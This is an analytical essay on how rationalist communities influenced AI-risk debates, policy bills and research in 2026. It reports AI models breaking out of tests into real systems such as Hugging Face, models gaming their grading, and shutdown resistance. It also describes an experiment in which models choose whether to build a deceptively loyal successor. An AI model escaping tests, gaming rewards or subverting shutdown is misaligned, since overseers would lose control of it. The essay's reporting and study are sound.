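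Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Altman had reasoned similarly when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015.

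Coxon had absorbed the communities' ideas before he worked on AI. According to the profile *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), he came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

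Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, by the Associated Press's count. They contained little that Yudkowsky had not written in *Time* three years earlier, so the argument alone can't explain why Yudkowsky was laughed at and Coxon caused a panic. Coxon had helped build the systems he was warning about and had given up his shares to leave. A senior colleague had publicly agreed with him. OpenAI and Anthropic had also admitted that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computers.

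The number in Hubinger's reply also caused confusion. Members of the rationalist community had traded estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that insiders can use 10 per cent as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, whereas most people would hear it as if an aircraft maker had admitted that one in ten of its next planes might crash. Engineers work out crash rates from many flights, but there is no record of past superintelligences, so Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement. It is therefore less precise than a crash rate, but this is not reassuring, because someone who finds the estimate worthless has no better grounds for putting the danger at zero.

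### The response in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described them as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill, co-sponsored by a Republican, to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee. The Republican leaders of the House, which had four working days left before the November elections, showed no urgency. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who brought up such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

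A kill switch works on a machine that does not resist being switched off. In the calculation about shutdown, the machine already has such a switch and disables it. A law requiring one is still useful for ordinary accidents, but it leaves open the problem that Yudkowsky's institute failed to solve in 2015. Representative Brad Sherman of California came closer to the communities' concern with his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, which sets aside AI as a tool in human hands and addresses the possibility that it will become a "creature" with its own objectives. His summary also expresses concern about AI becoming "self-aware", which the argument about drives does not require.

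Sanders and Casar unveiled their text on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal. One covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

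The first definition is much broader than Bostrom's because it includes machines that only equal people. A strict regulator might argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. The second is closer to the communities' thinking, but it depends on a system's capabilities and omits its goals. The government therefore wouldn't have to prove anything about a machine's goals, which is the weakest part of the argument for expecting disaster. Even a perfectly obedient system would be illegal if it was powerful enough.

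Other parts of the bill follow the old arguments closely. A new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help someone design weapons of mass destruction. The first two match the treacherous turn and the intelligence explosion, while the third is about human misuse. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

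Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill, but it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs. Max More had made the same argument to Yudkowsky that January, using ageing as his example.

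President Trump, the most powerful opponent, used the communities' word enthusiastically. He told the United Nations that week that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Bostrom had called such a win a decisive strategic advantage and thought it called for great care, but Trump took it as a reason to stay ahead of China, much as Landau-Taylor had predicted governments would.

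### Security failures or early warnings?

Computer-security specialists saw the summer's incidents as a familiar problem. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He thought better security practice might be a more attainable place to start, though he admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less comfortable. She thought 10,000 agents that learn to work together have the power of a collective, and that a smart and motivated collective will eventually find a way.

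In July, Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its models mainly to faulty operations, because someone had left the tests connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' reckless reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, since the break-ins required both the connection and the reasoning. But they lead to different fixes, and only the second suggests that a more capable model might get around restrictions that had been set up correctly.

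### The backlash and the argument from origins

Within days of the resignation, other people were investigating those who had given the warnings. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after 8 September. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with links to the White House, to industry lobbying groups and to the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. Johnston sides with the campaigners, and he found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so his count is weak evidence about doubters in general. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left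 who dismissed the warnings as corporate hype.

More careful writers asked what the history of the warnings implied. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, noted that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists. Marshall regarded the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as a mix of absurd ideas, and he was wary because so many people who predicted doom belonged to those circles. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argued more fully that judging how serious the warning is requires understanding the people who give it. He described a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people sang about humanity's past and future as the lights went down, before the organiser told them he didn't think they were going to make it.

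In *Rationalists*, Kleske (2026) extends the point to the companies, arguing that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind share an "origin story" in the same subculture. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) criticizes the subculture's influence on policy. Greenwood imagines a country that ignores aviation engineers and pays bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

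The usual answer is that a claim's origin does not settle whether it is true. LessWrong's members had given the same answer to the comparison with religion. Marshall agreed, writing that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine" (ERL was his abbreviation for the three movements). Greenwood's comparison with flying dogs only works for a reader who already finds the danger ridiculous. Unlike dogs' ability to fly, AI's abilities have been measured improving every few months, and AI has broken into Hugging Face.

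Origins do matter when people offer their belief itself as evidence, as Hubinger did when he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" it. Most of Coxon's readers could not check the technical case and had to decide how far to trust the experts. For them it matters whether the experts reached their views separately. If *n* people's errors are all correlated with one another to a degree *ρ*, their average estimate is worth only about

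*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent opinions. For 100 researchers with a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they read the same books and argue on the same site, this comes to just over three. A hundred worried rationalists are therefore much weaker evidence than they look. A few people who became worried by another route, such as Hinton after decades of work on neural networks, may count for as much as all of them.

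The discount applies to testimony, not to measurements. METR's investigators may have rationalist friends, but OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face. The discount also applies to investors on the other side who profit from unregulated AI and repeat one another's posts. They are not independent witnesses either, though that doesn't show they are wrong.

Duncan's concern about who should hold power is harder to dismiss. Even if everything the rationalists say about superintelligence is true, the public must still decide who will test the models and write the rules. If the testers, their funders and the companies' safety staff all know one another, the public has reason to want other inspectors as well.

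Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker at least argued about the claim itself. Pinker held that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising to omniscience, since every intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he needed only the observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, not a theory of intelligence. GPT-3 had failed to add one trophy to two, and an OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He wrote that progress would eventually level off, but that nobody had a good argument that it would stop just short of the human level. Alexander had the stronger argument about capability, but his reply does not show what such a machine would want, so it does not answer Pinker's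 older objection that people read a lust for power into mere intelligence.

### How plainly to speak of extinction

People who thought AI was dangerous disagreed about how to describe the danger. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's *Time* article, then became a full-time campaigner. His main concern is extinction, but he told Transformer that campaigners had to take "side roads" through people's worries about their children, their jobs and the data centre behind the school. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First agreed, arguing that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March had drawn at most a couple of hundred.

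The commentator Anton Leicht thought this approach would lose the issue that mattered most, because a movement that takes up every complaint about AI may win a law on data centres or child safety with nothing in it about superintelligence. He also worried that a clumsy popular campaign would waste the experts' credibility. Both sides could cite the data centre bill. Its findings put Hinton's warning before the Senate, as McCoy would hope, but only one of its eight conditions, the federal review of AI products, mentioned the future of humanity.

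Speaking plainly also carries risks. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, after recordings emerged in which he called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction and posted in an online forum of the protest group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's writer argued that an organised movement gives angry people something better to do, and pointed out that decades of alarm about the climate had not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives.

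After Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, criticized him for failing to say what anyone was supposed to do. Sanders, by contrast, proposed a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

By then Christiano, one of the most measured people in the field, no longer sounded moderate. He had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent in 2023. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He explained that training rewards models for high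 scores rather than for helping people, and that models were learning to game the grading. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2006 with a hypothetical example about tiny smiley faces, but Christiano was describing the behaviour of existing systems.

### The bills of December 2026

Three other proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before members of Congress in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares their main provisions with two from the Sanders–Casar ban.

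| Provision | Bill | Related argument in the communities | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one may build superintelligence | Sanders–Casar | A superintelligence could take over the world | None |
| Developers must remove the ability to subvert shutdown | Sanders–Casar | Machines would resist shutdown to achieve their goals | Operators need to be able to stop faulty equipment |
| The government may require limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI draft | Self-improvement could outrun human control | Regulators need time to test new systems |
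| Government evaluators work inside AI companies | SAFE AI draft | A model may be dangerous before its release | Inspectors already work inside nuclear plants |
| Developers are liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties | SAFE AI draft | None in particular | Product liability, and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face |
| The government must approve an advanced model before its release | MONITOR | Weak, since the danger may come earlier | Regulators approve medicines before sale |
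| The government may block dangerous models | All three | Good behaviour in a test may mislead | Regulators keep unsafe products off the market |

The limit on growth owes most to the old debates. Regulators don't limit how quickly a drug company's medicines improve, and the power to do this for AI makes sense mainly to someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, that AI could speed up its own development. The liability clause owes least to those debates. A lawyer who had never heard of superintelligence could have written it after reading about Hugging Face, and it would do nothing about extinction because no one would survive to bring a claim.

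AI models can do harm before they are released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and companies use their strongest models internally for months before anyone outside can use them. Schiff's approval rule treats a model like a new drug, which can hurt the public only once it is on sale. Resident evaluators would cover the period before release. Trahan's bill is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards.

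Most of the measures in the SAFE AI draft would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, at least half a year after Lifland and colleagues expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

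## What studies show about the communities' influence

Showing that the communities influenced anything requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without them. A congressional aide could propose a limit on how fast AI may improve without ever having heard of Overcoming Bias, even if the proposal resembles ideas from the 2008 debate. People have claimed that the communities influenced AI researchers, the public, governments, and even AI systems that learn from the communities' writing. Good evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, since a senator can act on an idea that most researchers reject.

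### AI researchers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday* by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the ideas reach researchers. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They illustrate the result with an imagined student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. Jacob Coxon's path to OpenAI and Anthropic began with the same book.

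The paper makes this route plausible, but it doesn't show how many researchers took it or what they would have thought otherwise. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community in the places where it is most active, which can reveal a lot about how members maintain their beliefs but not how common those beliefs are among researchers overall.

Researchers' own accounts provide a little evidence of the communities' influence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings as formative. They are probably right about what they read, but few people can say what they would have done if they had read something else. Citation counts would also be of limited help, because much of the argument took place in blog posts, and an academic who picked up an idea on LessWrong may cite Bostrom's book for it, or cite nobody.

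Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew certain terms. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had at most heard of it. For "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the figures were 8 and 77 per cent. "The AI alignment problem" was much better known, at 47 and 33 per cent. These gaps are less striking given that 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory.

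Yet 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent (51 + 63 − 100) accepted something close to the argument's conclusion while barely knowing its name. A survey of terms can therefore miss ideas that have spread under other names. These people might have got the idea from colleagues, films or their own reasoning, and a survey of beliefs can't show which.

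Field also found that people who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, and he suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Safety researchers, who made up about 9 per cent of the sample and came mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge, were both worried and well read on the subject, which could produce part of the correlation.

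His survey included a small experiment that avoids this problem. Each person read one of four randomly assigned passages: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning from 2000, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (a 2024 forecast of superintelligence), or an ordinary *Wired* article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. The passages made little difference to what people believed. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, which is enough to detect only a large effect. The experiment still counts against the idea that experts are persuaded as soon as they encounter the argument.

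A much larger survey suggests that researchers accept that the problem is important but not that it is urgent. Katja Grace's group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some of them read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI may follow people's instructions exactly and still not give them what they wanted. Of these, 54 per cent called it a very important problem or one of the most important, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Yudkowsky's readers would have disagreed with that last answer far more than with the other two.

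The researchers read the argument just before judging it, so their answers show that they found it reasonable, but not that they had already been thinking about it. AI Impacts also has close ties to the rationalist community, so researchers who thought the subject was silly may have been less willing to fill in its questionnaire.

### The public

Polls regularly find that large majorities of Americans want caution. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 70 per cent agreed. In a survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates the next year, about 40 per cent agreed. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a ban, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until it is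 proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

These poll answers don't show that the communities persuaded anyone. Most people would want proof that a new aircraft is safe, and they could want the same for AI without any theory of superintelligence. Respondents also didn't have to give up a better medicine or a cheaper service for the caution they favoured.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, examined whether hearing the argument in person changed people's views. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 estimated both before and after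 the event the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between bands such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the median only had to cross from one band to the next. How much people changed their answers depended on how much they already knew.

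| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern among the others is clearer and fits the idea that the argument persuades newcomers who give it an hour. But newcomers are easier to persuade on any subject, and a sceptical lecturer might have shifted them just as far the other way. Kestin and Soares had no comparison audience and did not ask people again a month later. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate before the talk that was ten times the 5 per cent AI researchers had given to a similar question in the 2023 survey.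 Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This supports the campaigner John Sherman's view that the public has to reach the subject indirectly. It also suggests that public worry about AI could grow a great deal without much influence from the communities' main argument.

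### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the argument has had a harmful influence by drawing attention away from damage AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the literature on existential risk and likewise concluded that such speculation hinders the regulation of present harms. They wanted less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people and institutions use AI.

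In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

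The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction from those harms should have lowered the ratings. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

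The only sign of distraction from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated those harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after the same correction, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

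This is good evidence that people who start to worry about extinction do not stop worrying about deepfakes. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. They also did not measure how policymakers divide their time, which is what critics care about most. Although a person can worry about both risks at once, a Senate committee that holds ten hearings on AI a year and devotes three to superintelligence has only seven for other AI issues.

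In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this institutional version as the claim that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. The argument also needs the premise that these effects take attention from present harms.

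Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of these claims. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both that growth and the increase in worry about extinction. Executives dominated policy in other industries long before anyone discussed superintelligence, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues did accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, so people with different worries could want to spend the same money differently.

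The paper's conclusion that the argument is largely unsupported seems fair, though it doesn't prove that distraction never happens. Newsom's signatures show that California could do both in one year, but not how many laws on bias it would have passed if Wiener's bill had taken up less of the debate. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has organised much of this campaigning.

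### Money and fellows in Washington

The best evidence of influence on policy comes from reporters. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit set up with Open Philanthropy's help, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards remote catastrophes and towards licensing rules that would suit the largest companies. Horizon replied that the fellowship was not meant to promote particular policies, and Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation.

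That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy during the year and had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND defended its independence. Among other things, the order required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's bill used the same threshold a few months later.

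These reports show that people who shared the communities' concerns had money and access, but not what the access changed. The order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and civil servants who wanted to watch the most powerful models would have needed some threshold no matter who advised them. Comparing offices that had fellows with those that did not would also mislead, because an office that asks for an AI fellow probably cares about AI already. A fairer study would look only at offices that asked for a fellow, and compare the bills later sponsored by those that got one and those that did not. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

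Later events suggest that it is easier to influence a policy's drafting than its outcome. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Newsom vetoed the California bill that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored. The clearest link is between Sanders's meeting with Yudkowsky and Soares and his data centre bill, but most of the bill's conditions had little to do with superintelligence.

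### TESCREAL and the argument from ancestry

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much broader claim about why companies are trying to build general AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the outlook behind much of the pursuit of general AI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices persist among people who build AI, and that these people use the language of safety and of "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their 2024 paper.

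Some of the historical links that Gebru and Torres draw are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and several of the later movements shared members with the Extropians' mailing list. But an idea's origins don't establish its present influence. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and researchers who calculate correlations today are not continuing his eugenics programme. Gebru and Torres need evidence that the old attitudes still change what people build, and that people without those attitudes would have built something else.

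In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with roots in effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accepts part of their case and compares the shared beliefs to liberal democracy. A medieval peasant would notice at once that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing, both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI is among the most important technologies. An outsider who doesn't know they share these assumptions will find their quarrel hard to follow.

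Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan also argues that the main disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to kill everyone within thirty years, whatever they think of people in the distant future.

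Shared intellectual roots also explain little about what people want done about AI. Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the TESCREAL bundle, but the two want opposite things. Torres, who left longtermism and now considers it dangerous, supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. That position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than Andreessen's is.

The label is more useful for finding assumptions that nobody in an argument is testing. If both sides assume that superintelligence is possible and close, their debate will not test that assumption. The label explains a few founders' reasons for building general AI better than it explains the industry's. Legg and Altman read the communities' arguments, but the companies that bid for Hinton's start-up in 2012 had ordinary commercial reasons.

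The paper on TESCREAL and the one by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday*. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press interview with several contributors, the presenter quotes the issue's argument that a small group of industrialists limits what mainstream computer science can publish. Readers should therefore be careful about counting the two papers as separate confirmations, just as they should be careful about counting each worried rationalist as independent evidence.

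### Do stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Language models learn from text, some of which describes machines that deceive people or resist shutdown. If a model learns from these descriptions how an AI is supposed to behave, people who wrote them as warnings may have helped cause the behavior they warned about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model that differed only in their training text about AI.

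Each version had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most material about AI, along with fiction about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

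The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, drawn from a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own goals while appearing to comply. Some questions were based on articles and interviews, and others on textbooks. The researchers wrote the invented documents to match the first group and kept the textbook questions aside to see whether any effect would spread.

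| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the material on AI cut bad choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI made this model worse. Adding documents about bad behaviour had a smaller effect, raising the rate by six points on questions that the documents closely matched and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so a rate of 51 per cent looks more like random choice than a preference for the bad option.

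These figures describe models before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a predictor of text into an assistant. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also made the bad choice less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on plenty of bad behaviour may make it easier for a model to learn what to avoid, though bad examples added late in training did have a lasting effect.

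The experiment supports only part of the worry. Stories about AI can change how a model answers, but good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. If this holds for bigger models, developers should add good examples instead of asking people to stop writing warnings, since this worked far better than removing text about AI. Adding them lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average. The result may not hold, because the models were far weaker than commercial ones and only had to choose between two written options, not work alone for hours with access to real computers. The researchers also could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

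None of this shows how much of the effect comes from LessWrong or the mailing lists. The filter removed about 9 per cent of the main training text, or 46 billion tokens, including news, films, product announcements and any other page that used the blocked terms. If the communities had written a billion of those tokens, which is only a guess, they would account for about 2 per cent of what the filter removed.

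Even a small share of the training data could matter if it closely resembled the test situations, such as essays on why a machine would resist shutdown rather than chatbot reviews. Timing also matters. In one comparison, a model given about 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of training made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for a model given roughly ten times as many from the start. Researchers could settle the question by removing only the communities' sites from the training data and training the model again.

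Shanahan and Singler studied the same question by reading Claude's conversations instead of training models. The sources they recognised included scripture, science fiction, academic papers from small intellectual movements, and social media posts from little-known online communities. But reading the conversations can't show how much each source contributed.

The communities also did much to raise concern about their own writing. Tice and colleagues say much of their initial interest in the subject came from essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers Janus and nostalgebraist.

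### Would the arguments have spread anyway?

Turing and Good had described machines taking control and improving themselves decades before the Extropians started their mailing list. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described most of the alignment problem when he warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really wanted. He liked to illustrate this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. The smiley-face machine that Yudkowsky described to Hibbard also fulfills a request in a way nobody wanted.

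This shows that clever people could reach the arguments without the communities, but not that anyone would have acted on them. Very few scientists worked on the problem in the thirty years after Good's 1965 paper. The mailing lists kept a small group arguing about it until some of them had institutes, donors and jobs at AI companies. If the communities made a difference, it was probably more by sustaining that discussion than by having the ideas first.

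Films are another possible source, and they reached far more people. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mostly traced the dominant stories about AI to science fiction, not to the state of the technology. One of them thought the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books made superintelligence easy to talk about without showing that it was the greatest risk. A voter who fears a robot uprising may never have come across an idea that began on a mailing list. But films usually give their machines hatred or ambition, so someone who worries about a machine with a harmless-sounding goal more likely got the idea, directly or indirectly, from the communities or from Wiener.

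The strongest rival explanation is that progress in AI changed people's minds. Public concern rose after ChatGPT's release, not after Bostrom's book. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, the study of 884 posts, found that even LessWrong's discussion shifted towards the misuse of existing systems after ChatGPT's release. Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on neural networks for decades, has said that ChatGPT made him take the danger seriously.

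Geoffrey Hinton's case is unusually well documented because a *New Yorker* reporter was present when he talked to Bostrom in 2015. Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and feared that political systems would use it to terrorise people. He knew who Bostrom was and continued his research. In 2023, after seeing what the latest language models could do, he left Google and said he no longer thought human-level AI was thirty to fifty years away.

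Bostrom's arguments had been available to Hinton for years before he changed his mind, so they can't explain the timing, though they may explain what he feared afterwards. In 2015 he worried about governments, but in 2023 he warned that a machine able to set its own subgoals would soon seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom had both published that argument long before, but Hinton could also have quickly worked it out himself.
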